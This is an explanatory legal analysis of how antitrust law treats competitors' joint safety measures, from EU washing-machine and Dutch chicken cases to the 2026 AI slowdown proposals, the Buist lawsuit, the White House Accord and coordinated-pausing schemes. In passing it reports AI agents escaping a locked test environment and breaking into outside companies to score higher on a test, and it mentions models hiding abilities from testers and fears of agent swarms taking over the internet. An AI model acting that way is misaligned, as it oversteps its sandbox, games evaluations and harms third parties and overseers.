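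Several groups, including the research organisation RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI safety. In September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In November most experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred guidance or prompt review letters to a new exemption for AI.

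New guidelines could reassure company lawyers about joint testing and shared warnings. They would offer little reassurance about jointly withdrawing a product unless the agencies departed from their old approach.

### How Europe weighs a restriction

The EU treaty has an exception that the Sherman Act lacks. Article 101(3) allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions:

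1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to those aims.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The treaty thus allows an agreement's benefits to justify the loss of competition, an argument the US Supreme Court refused to consider in *Professional Engineers*. The companies must prove all four points, and a large benefit under the first cannot make up for failing the fourth.

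### The washing machines

The European Commission applied these conditions in *CECED* (1999) to an agreement to withdraw inefficient washing machines. European shops had to label the machines from A, the most efficient, to G. CECED was the trade association of Europe's appliance makers, and its members and the other participants accounted for more than 90 percent of European washing machine sales. They agreed to stop making or importing machines graded E, F and G, and later most of those graded D.

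The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition because shoppers would lose the least efficient machines, which were often cheaper to buy, and manufacturers would lose one way of competing for buyers. The Commission then considered the four conditions.

The first was easy to meet, because the remaining machines would use less electricity and so cause less pollution from power stations. The Commission used an estimate that the agreement would avoid 3.5 million tons of carbon dioxide and 17,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. It valued the damage avoided at €41 to €61 per ton of carbon dioxide and €4,000 to €7,000 per ton of sulphur dioxide. Avoiding the carbon dioxide alone would therefore be worth €144 million to €214 million a year.

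On the second condition, the Commission estimated that buyers who paid more for a more efficient machine would recover the difference through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months, depending mainly on electricity prices and how often they used it. It also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. The Commission said these benefits would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers saved nothing.

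The manufacturers might have achieved the same result by informing shoppers better or by setting a target for the industry's average consumption. The Commission doubted that either of these milder measures would work as well, so it accepted the ban as indispensable. The agreement also met the fourth condition, even though the companies held more than 90 percent of the market, because they would still compete on price, brand and technical performance and could make machines as efficient as they liked. By contrast, the diesel carmakers that the Commission fined in 2021 had agreed not to compete to do better than the law required.

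The Commission's approval gave the manufacturers protection that no American letter could. At the time, companies notified the Commission of their agreement. Only the Commission could grant an exemption, and national courts could not overrule it. The Commission relied on forecasts, however. In 2007 the manufacturers announced that they would make no more such agreements for large appliances and asked for legislation instead, complaining that governments did too little to police the market.

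A and B could present their case in the same form. If the withdrawal cost customers $40 million and prevented six deaths, and the authority valued each death avoided at $10 million, the benefit would be $60 million. A and B would still have to persuade the authority that their estimate of six deaths was sound, and that a clear warning label or compulsory training would not prevent most of those deaths. But the authority would at least weigh the benefit against the cost, whereas an American court would consider only the $40 million cost.

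### The chickens

A calculation can also count against the companies. In 2013 Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned the "Chicken of Tomorrow". By 2020 the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met higher minimum standards. Farmers would raise slower-growing breeds, give the birds more room and use fewer antibiotics. Supermarkets would stop selling the cheapest ordinary chicken.

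The Dutch competition authority, known as ACM, published its analysis in January 2015. It asked consumers to choose between packs of chicken that differed in price and in how farmers had raised the birds, and inferred from their answers what the improvements were worth to them. For each kilogram of chicken fillet, consumers would pay 68 cents for the better treatment of the birds and 14 cents for the environmental improvements. They put no measurable value on the benefits to public health. ACM estimated the extra cost at €1.46, so the net result for consumers was

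€0.68 + €0.14 − €1.46 = −€0.64 per kilogram.

The plan therefore failed the second condition. Each supermarket could still improve its own chicken, but ACM would not let them agree to remove the alternative.

Critics fairly objected that the method counted a chicken's suffering only to the extent that shoppers would pay to prevent it. People may also choose differently when shopping than when voting on a law. The washing-machine decision avoided much of this problem because buyers saved money and the Commission used estimates of pollution damage rather than asking shoppers what clean air was worth to them.

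Later events supported ACM's decision. When ACM looked again in 2020, it found that each supermarket had introduced chicken that met higher welfare standards than the joint plan would have required. Animal-welfare groups had campaigned for better chicken, and the supermarkets had competed to offer it. The agreement might have set a lower standard that everyone then treated as sufficient. A and B might not see the same result, because shoppers can read a welfare label more easily than they can judge a vapour.

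### Self-assessment and the newer guidance

European companies can no longer get the kind of approval the washing-machine makers received. Since May 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions, and to prove that it does if an authority or a customer challenges them. The Commission can write an informal guidance letter about a new or unresolved question. In July 2025 it gave favourable guidance to port operators that wanted to buy battery-powered container equipment together. These letters do not bind national courts, so they are more like American review letters than the old exemptions.

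In June 2023 the Commission published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with a chapter on sustainability agreements. It defined sustainability broadly enough to include human rights, animal welfare and healthier food as well as the environment. The chapter recognises that an industry standard may require companies to phase out or withdraw a product. The Commission considers such a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

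- The process is transparent, and every interested competitor can take part.
- Companies that do not want to take part are under no obligation to comply.
- Participants may go beyond the standard.
- They exchange no more commercially sensitive information than they need.
- Outsiders get effective and fair access to the results.
- The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

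A and B would fail the last condition, because they have nearly the whole market and the withdrawal forces customers to pay more. They could still try to satisfy Article 101(3) directly, as the washing-machine makers did, whose large market share was even more obvious. But the guidelines are stricter than *CECED* about benefits to outsiders. These count only if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the customers who pay, and the customers' share of the benefits must be large enough to compensate them. Decorators saved from the vapour are customers, but their neighbours may never have bought a can, so the benefit to neighbours might not count.

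In October 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on environmental agreements between competitors. It generally requires that customers in the affected market receive a fair share of the benefits, but it makes an exception for agreements that fight climate change, where companies may count the benefits to all British consumers. The CMA reasoned that climate change threatens everyone and that the need for action is exceptional. The exception does not cover other grave dangers, and the guidance does not cover wider social aims such as working conditions.

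The CMA also invites companies to discuss their plans with it. If they do so openly and deal with any concerns it raises, the CMA does not expect to take enforcement action against them, and it will not fine them if it later changes its mind. In December 2023 it gave favourable advice on a plan for supermarkets to make joint long-term commitments to buy Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa. A customer who believes an agreement broke the law can still sue.

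### Permission in Australia

Australia gives companies a firmer answer than the FTC does, mainly because its approvals have more legal force. When the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) authorises an agreement, neither it nor a private plaintiff can bring a competition case over the conduct covered. *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions* (Parisi, 2025) compares the FTC's procedure with those of Australia and Brazil and recommends changes to the scope and process of the FTC's.

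Competitors who want approval to jointly restrict what they sell must satisfy the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) that the public benefit would outweigh the public harm, including the lost competition. Public benefit is a broad term, and the ACCC has accepted health, safety and environmental gains. It publishes the application, invites comments from anyone affected and issues a draft decision before the final one. It normally has six months to decide. It can attach conditions and a time limit to its approval, and opponents can ask a tribunal to review the decision. In an emergency it can grant temporary permission within days, as it did for supermarkets in March 2020.

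The ACCC has authorised a form of boycott on safety grounds. Agsafe, an industry body, trains and accredits the people who store and sell farm chemicals in Australia. The authorisation let its members refuse to supply premises that did not meet its standards. A and B could propose a similar rule to sell the cheap stripper only through shops with trained staff. C could object during the consultation, and the ACCC could require an independent appeal for any shop that A and B cut off.

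The infant formula makers had permission for much longer, but eventually lost it. In 1992 they agreed not to advertise formula for babies under 12 months to the public or give free samples to mothers, in line with an international code meant to protect breastfeeding. The agreement restricted competition, since a new brand could not use advertising to win parents away from an established one. Australia's competition authorities still authorised it repeatedly because they accepted that it protected babies' health.

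Over time the agreement covered less of the marketing parents saw. Companies could still advertise milk for toddlers, often in packaging that resembled their baby formula, and some sellers had never signed. In 2021 the ACCC renewed the authorisation for only three years. A review for the health department then concluded that voluntary rules were no longer adequate, and the government said it would replace them with compulsory ones. In early 2025 the ACCC refused the industry's request for another renewal because it was no longer satisfied that the benefits outweighed the harm.

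After the refusal, each manufacturer could still decide on its own not to market baby formula, but it could no longer safely rely on an agreement that its rivals would do the same.

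## What happened when AI companies proposed to slow down together?

The AI developers that began discussing a joint slowdown in 2026 had neither Australian-style approval nor an exemption from Congress. They held much of the discussion in public, and subscribers sued them six days after the most important essay in that discussion appeared.

### From a conditional pause to a public appeal

Anthropic opened the discussion on June 4 with its essay about a conditional pause. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Felstead notes that the company stressed AI had not reached that point. But its model Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The article describes Anthropic as the first frontier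 developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

A conditional offer is awkward under antitrust law because it invites rivals to agree. If A's chief executive announces that A will withdraw the cheap paint stripper as soon as B does, B's lawyers will want B to reply very carefully.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the internet. They had broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement to pause, so the pause raised no problem under Section 1.

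Later that month employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which gathered more than 1,200 signatures. They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

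Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the OpenAI incident had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

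1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well, but he did not propose to halt training.

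Amodei recognised that the second step raises the antitrust problem. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". It would help, he added, if the US government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them, and it would need to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). A waiver for discussions would be narrower than his proposal, and might let executives discuss a speed limit without protecting the one they agreed on.

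Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed the call for a slowdown. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not hold off until it had an exemption from antitrust law or lawmakers had acted. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

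Those two statements weakened the companies' legal position. Until then, they could describe themselves as asking the government for rules or permission, which the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine lets rivals do together. A company that says it will not wait for the government has a harder time arguing that it is only petitioning. The antitrust risk also depends on what the companies were working on. Shared safety tests would raise few concerns, but a common limit on the pace of development would raise serious ones.

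### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

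The plaintiffs allege that the four companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) reports their claim that most of the coordination took place on the day Amodei published his essay.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and they accept that any of the companies may slow down by itself. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". These concessions barely weaken their case, because under *Professional Engineers* genuine fears would not excuse an anticompetitive agreement.

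Stan reports that the complaint's factual sources are all press reports or public statements by named executives. It cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. They add that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency compelled the companies to act.

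They also argue that the companies showed they knew they were coordinating by asking whether the conduct was lawful, and showed intent by going ahead anyway. The first inference deserves little weight, because the Justice Department invites companies to ask about a plan before carrying it out, and companies wouldn't ask if asking were evidence of guilt. The second is more damaging, because Altman had said openly that OpenAI would not wait for an answer.

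### Can public statements add up to an agreement?

The lack of a signed agreement does little to help the companies, because Section 1 also covers tacit understandings. Publicity is no defence either, since A and B would still have exchanged promises if they had done it through newspaper advertisements.

The plaintiffs must still show that the companies committed to doing something. Four executives who say that AI should slow down share an opinion, as people in the same industry often do. In the public statements at the centre of the case, none of them appears to have promised a rival to slow down by a particular amount or from a particular date. Amodei called for limits that companies would still have to negotiate, with government support for the legally difficult parts. The most natural reading is that he was proposing an agreement, and a proposal that nobody has accepted does not violate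 Section 1. Praising an essay is only weak evidence of accepting the proposal in it.

Other parts of the record help the plaintiffs. In *Twombly* the telephone companies won because each had its own reasons to behave as it did. AI developers also had their own reasons to be careful after July, since another escape could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. But the employees' petition suggests that these reasons were not strong enough to make a company slow down alone. If competitive pressure stops any company from doing so, a slowdown by all four would be hard to explain without an agreement. The signatories were employees speaking for themselves, which limits how far a court could hold their words against the companies. However, OpenAI helped with the text.

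Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a practical benefit, but an antitrust lawyer would say it describes the harm, because a company that slows down alone risks losing customers, and the agreement removes that risk.

Even the use of outside evaluators could become evidence of an agreement. Amodei called their access the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and Felstead pointed out that a reliable check helps to prove an agreement exists. An evaluator who looks for dangerous behaviour in one company's models is plainly doing safety work. But if the same evaluator told OpenAI how fast Anthropic was training, the arrangement would look much more like the dressmakers' inspections.

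The plaintiffs can also suggest a commercial motive. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the race. A leading company may gain most from a rule that keeps everyone at the same speed. Amodei may still have been sincere, and the plaintiffs do not have to prove otherwise under Section 1.

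The evidence is stronger against some defendants than others. According to Lehane's statement, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were in direct contact for several weeks. The statement does not mention SpaceXAI, and Musk's public support looks more like a shared opinion than an agreement. At the outset, the plaintiffs need only show that an agreement is plausible. They have a reasonable chance of doing so for the first three companies and a poorer chance for SpaceXAI. If the case survives, the companies will probably have to hand over messages and notes from those weeks, which should show whether they were discussing tests or speed.

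### Did anything slow down, and did subscribers lose by it?

The case is weakest on harm because the plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, before a slowdown could have made much difference to any product. On September 29 OpenAI unveiled many new products at its developer conference (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Two months later Amodei himself wrote that "now everything is happening faster".

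This does not prove that the companies kept competing at full speed. OpenAI must have begun work on those products well before September, and an industry can slow down and still move quickly. The proper comparison is with how fast the products would have improved without any agreement. But the plaintiffs have to provide that comparison, and when they sued, they had no delayed model or higher price to base it on.

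Rivals can violate Section 1 by making an agreement, even if they never carry it out. If the judge applied the per se rule, the plaintiffs could prove a violation without showing harm to the market. To collect damages, though, they must show that the agreement injured their own business or property. For an injunction, they need only show that it threatens to do so, which suits a case about future products much better.

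Suppose they proved that slower progress had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less to each of ten million people. The loss after a year would be

$1 × 12 × 10,000,000 = $120 million,

and the court would triple it to $360 million. Any one of the four companies could have to pay the whole sum. The arithmetic is simple, but the $1 would be extremely hard to prove, because an expert would have to estimate the value of a model that nobody had trained.

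The companies may also argue that subscribers pay for the service as it is this month and can cancel if it disappoints them. That is a fair point about damages, but it would go too far as a general rule, because antitrust law also protects competition to improve products. The smog and diesel cases against carmakers relied on that protection, but public enforcers brought them and did not have to calculate what any driver had lost.

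In another case, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send the dispute to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The *Buist* plaintiffs' theory is more conventional because they accuse direct competitors of restricting output together. No ruling in their case appears to have been reported by early December.

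### The White House Accord

On September 29, 11 days after the subscribers sued, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI and ordered federal agencies to use it.) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for his AI company and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

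The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including the risk that it helps with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or hacks into systems by itself.
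- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. The Accord says that turning these measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

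Accounts of the Accord mention no statute authorizing it and no antitrust protection. The President could not have granted that protection by signing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires public notice and a written finding from the Attorney General, and there is no sign of either before the executives met at the White House. Without these steps, the companies have only official encouragement, which was not a defense for the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

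Most of what the companies promised needs little legal protection. A company that audits its own controls doesn't restrict anyone's output, and the reported terms don't limit how fast anyone may develop or release a model. Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The Accord therefore leaves out the part of Amodei's plan that he thought required a waiver.

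The regular meetings carry more risk. Standards for testing models would be easy to defend if outsiders could take part and each company remained free to make its own release decisions. An agreement to wait three months between major models would be an output restriction, even if the companies called it a "best practice." Nvidia's presence could also be a problem because it supplies chips to AI developers. If the others asked it to stop selling to a developer that had failed an audit, they would be doing what A and B did when they asked the solvent supplier to cut C off. Nothing in the reported terms suggests such a penalty.

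The Accord may still help the companies a little if somebody challenges their safety work. They could cite the President's signature as evidence of an honest purpose, much as the carmakers could have cited a federal agency's support for their braking pledge. The Accord is less useful to the defendants in *Buist* because they signed it after the alleged agreement and after the subscribers sued. It also covers controls and audits, while the subscribers are complaining about speed.

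### Anthropic slows down by itself

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed some of its own work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, first outlined possible federal legislation, including outside testing and a limit on how quickly AI may help to build more powerful AI. He then described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily and unilaterally:

- It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues.
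- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

These steps restrict what Anthropic develops and sells more plainly than anything in the Accord. But Section 1 does not apply if Anthropic decided on them alone, as A did when it withdrew the cheap stripper in January. Anthropic doesn't need a safer alternative, a government finding or a convincing estimate of the danger to stay within the law, even if it is wrong about the risk.

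Competitors can still train and release models while Anthropic waits. Amodei hopes they will follow its example through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies adopt one another's safety practices because recruits, customers and the press come to expect them. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. Rivals who respond to that pressure are competing on safety, which antitrust law encourages.

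The word "unilateral" does not settle the matter, however, because a court looks at what the companies did. Unlike in September, the *Buist* plaintiffs could now point to a delayed model and an interrupted release schedule, and claim that Anthropic was carrying out its part of the agreement. Anthropic's best answer is that its delay does not depend on anyone else's. It tied the release pause to its own misuse filters, and it announced the training delay without requiring any rival to match it. In June, by contrast, it had made its willingness to pause depend on what the others did.

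A second company could lawfully follow. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also wants to pace development. If it reads Amodei's essay, reviews its own test results and postpones a model, it has done no more than B did in February. But after the September statements and several weeks of joint work, OpenAI would need good records to show that it had decided alone.

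## Which of these protections would cover an agreement about frontier AI?

A developer that slows down alone needs no antitrust protection. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers that want to act together have more room than one might assume from the debate over a special exemption, and points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. How much those routes help depends on what the companies want to agree on.

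Five possible agreements among the few companies that make frontier models run from the mildest to the most restrictive:

1. Warnings: the companies tell one another about attacks on their systems and dangerous behaviour in their models.
2. Joint testing: they test one another's models for dangerous abilities, including models they have not yet released.
3. A common release standard: they help to write a test that a model should pass before release, and each company applies it to its own models.
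4. Selective access: for a set period, they sell models that are very good at hacking only to chosen defenders, such as the makers of browsers and operating systems.
5. A binding pause: they sign a contract to stop developing and releasing certain models when a test reveals a danger, until a stated condition is met.

The table shows how far each American protection would reach.

| Agreement | Joint research Act | Standards-body Act | 2015 cybersecurity Act | State supervision | Section 708 | Justice Department letter |
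|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Covers research information | No | Covers cyber threats only | Needs a new state law | Possible but excessive | Probably favourable |
| Joint testing | Covers it, if the companies sign a contract | Covers only a standards body's own certification | Covers cyber defence only | Needs a new state law | Possible but excessive | Probably favourable |
| Common release standard | Covers the research behind it | Covers the body, not the companies | No | Needs a new state law | Possible | Favourable only if companies may depart from the standard |
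| Selective access | Covers joint research, not the limit on sales | No | Covers sharing of security flaws, not the limit on sales | Needs a new state law | Good fit | Possible for a short scheme with open criteria |
| Binding pause | No | No | No | Needs a new state law and close review | Possible but untested | Very unlikely |

### Warnings and joint testing

The 2015 cybersecurity Act lets developers tell one another how a hacker tried to break in. It probably also covers part of what OpenAI learned in July, when its agents broke into two outside companies, because a description of the agents' methods would help others block the same attack. The Act is a poor fit for warnings that a model hides its abilities from testers or can help someone make a dangerous biological virus, since neither is an attack on a computer system. Developers could instead share those warnings under the joint research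 Act, which covers exchanging research information.

They may soon need it for cyber threats as well, if Congress lets the 2015 Act lapse again. Banks, utilities and other industries want the Act's protections extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

Some developers already exchange warnings. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead notes that few details of how the agreement works are public. Secrecy makes sense for security flaws that nobody has fixed, but it keeps outsiders from checking that the members don't discuss their business plans.

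Developers have also begun joint testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Any customer could already use those models, so neither company learned much about the other's plans. Testing is more useful before release, when a developer can still fix a model or withhold it. But collaboration on unreleased models may face greater antitrust uncertainty, according to Lawfare. An engineer who tests a rival's next model learns how good it is and can guess when it will go on sale. If both companies learn this, each may feel less pressure to release its own model quickly.

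The companies can reduce the problem by having an outside laboratory run the tests and report only the safety results. They should also sign a contract and file a notice under the joint research Act. Felstead points out that although the Act defines a joint venture broadly, it guarantees the rule of reason to people making or performing "a contract". An informal arrangement between engineers might therefore get no protection. After the tests, each company must decide for itself whether to release its model.

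### A common release standard

Suppose a standards body devises a test of how much a model helps a beginner grow a dangerous virus, and recommends against releasing any model that scores above a certain level. One antitrust expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standards organisation might deal effectively with safety under current law. That hope is reasonable if the standard is advisory, because a developer could still release a model that failed, explain why it thought the test was wrong, and let customers and regulators judge the explanation. But if the developers promise one another not to release models that fail, they have agreed to restrict output.

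The body would also need members who do not sell frontier models, because a group of only large developers would struggle to show the balance of interests that the standards-body Act requires. Security officials, biologists, business customers, small developers and publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have reasons to question a standard that favored the leading companies.

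Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for most products. A and B can publish exactly how they measure solvent vapour, because publishing the method does not change how much vapour a solvent gives off. But an AI developer can train a model to do well on a published test without making the model any safer. Some of the test therefore has to stay secret, but a developer whose model fails needs to know why in order to challenge the result. The body could publish the ability it measures, the pass mark and the scoring method, but keep the questions private. If a developer appealed, an independent reviewer could inspect the questions.

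### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and withheld it from the public. The model had found thousands of security flaws in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under the arrangement, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing, the companies could use the model only to find and fix flaws, and they would share what they learned.

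Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the project risks violating Section 1 because powerful companies that exchange technical information in private may start to coordinate their business as well. The companies left out could also call the project a group boycott. Google could use the model to secure its browser while competing browser makers waited, and CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, got the model before smaller ones did. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also absent, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies maintained critical infrastructure.

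The boycott argument is weak if Anthropic alone chose the participants, because a company acting independently may generally choose its customers. The argument would be much stronger if the participants had helped decide whom to exclude, for example if Google had asked Anthropic to refuse another browser maker. It would also be stronger against several developers that promised one another to limit access, because a browser maker refused by one could not turn to another.

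A short head start is easier to defend than a long one. On June 9, about two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the added safeguards, which sent some requests to a weaker model.

The 2015 Act would protect much of the participants' exchange of information about flaws and repairs, but it excludes boycotts. If several developers wanted to limit access together, section 708 of the Defense Production Act would suit them best. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defence, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", which is the purpose of selective access.

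Singh recommends a business review letter, which could limit the information exchanged, the length of the exclusive period and the permitted uses of the model. This is sensible advice for future projects of this kind, but the Justice Department reviews only proposed conduct, so a request would have come too late for Glasswing once the companies had started.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a detailed plan for a joint halt. It has five steps:

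1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model secures it, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
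5. The developers resume work once a safety threshold has been reached.

This pause begins only after a model fails a test, unlike a general moratorium. The antitrust problem arises mainly at the third step, where a developer may have to stop work because a competitor's model failed a test, even though its own model has not. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange this, and their legal risks differ greatly.

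Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results and stop in response to public pressure. They promise their competitors nothing, so the antitrust risk is low. Alaga and Schuett like this version least, because nobody can make a developer stop if the profits from continuing are large enough.

A voluntary promise can also turn into an agreement. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious competitor that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it could hardly help another company without that company's consent. OpenAI expected to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and each of those could break Section 1.

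A pausing agreement is a contract among developers to hire an outside tester, report failures to one another, stop work when any member's model fails, and pay a penalty if they break the contract. Felstead thinks a court could well hold this contract per se illegal as an output restriction.

Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that developers might avoid the antitrust problem if each instead signed separately with the Frontier Model Forum, which would make pausing a condition of membership. This probably would not work, because the Supreme Court treated the engineers' ban on competitive bidding as an agreement among the engineers, even though it was also a rule of a membership body.

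With a mutual auditor, all the developers hire the same outside organisation, which tests every model and tells everyone when to stop and resume. Alaga and Schuett find this version particularly promising because the auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and be less biased than a company testing its own product.

Felstead considers the mutual auditor easier to defend than a direct contract. If the tests are objective and the auditor is independent, the developers can at least argue that the rule of reason applies. But one company's failure on a test still stops another company's work. Each developer would also probably insist that its contract take effect only once its competitors had signed, and a plaintiff would show that clause to the jury.

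Under required pausing, the law orders developers to test their models and stop when one fails. They do not need a safe harbor because they do not need to agree on anything.

The pausing agreement and the mutual auditor need a safe harbor. Neither fits the joint research Act, the standards-body Act or the 2015 Act. Even if the Justice Department were willing to write a favourable letter, the letter would not stop private lawsuits. The remaining options are section 708 and state supervision.

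Suppose four developers sign a contract under which government testers will examine their models. If any model proves able to shut down a power grid without human help, all four must stop training models above a stated size for 60 days. Officials may extend the pause or end it early. A developer that breaks the contract pays a large penalty.

### The pause under section 708

The President, or an official with delegated authority, must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". A model that can shut down a power grid would meet that test, because the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and critical infrastructure. The word "may" means that officials would not have to prove that an attack was likely. They would have more trouble justifying a pause meant to prevent AI from improving itself until humans can't control it. That danger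 could be far greater than a power cut, but officials would have to connect it to defence or infrastructure, because a general fear about the future would not be enough.

The agreement must also help to provide for the national defence. Other recent agreements under section 708 aim to increase production. A Pentagon official said that munitions suppliers could use such agreements to "essentially collude" on ways to raise output, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026). The AI developers would be asking to produce less. The present wording probably allows that, and the 1951 credit program is a loose precedent, but a judge might still hesitate.

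Politics is a more immediate obstacle than wording, because the defence covers only agreements that the President initiates. In October 2026 the Trump administration called the AI companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A month earlier, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Ferguson could not veto an agreement, since the Attorney General only has to consult him. But an administration that thinks the companies want protection from competition is unlikely to initiate an agreement among them. Even if a later President did, the defence would not cover the companies' discussions in 2026.

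Next, the Attorney General would have to rule out milder arrangements, such as sharing the test results and letting each developer decide what to do. The best evidence that sharing results isn't enough would be that a developer had kept training a similar model after learning that a competitor's model had failed. The Attorney General would also have to explain why the developers must stop training and not just delay release. One good reason is that a model can escape or be stolen before its release.

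This test favours a narrow pause. A 60-day halt for one kind of model after one kind of failure is fairly easy to compare with milder measures. A general promise to slow AI progress is harder to compare, because an opponent can nearly always suggest a smaller slowdown that would restrict competition less.

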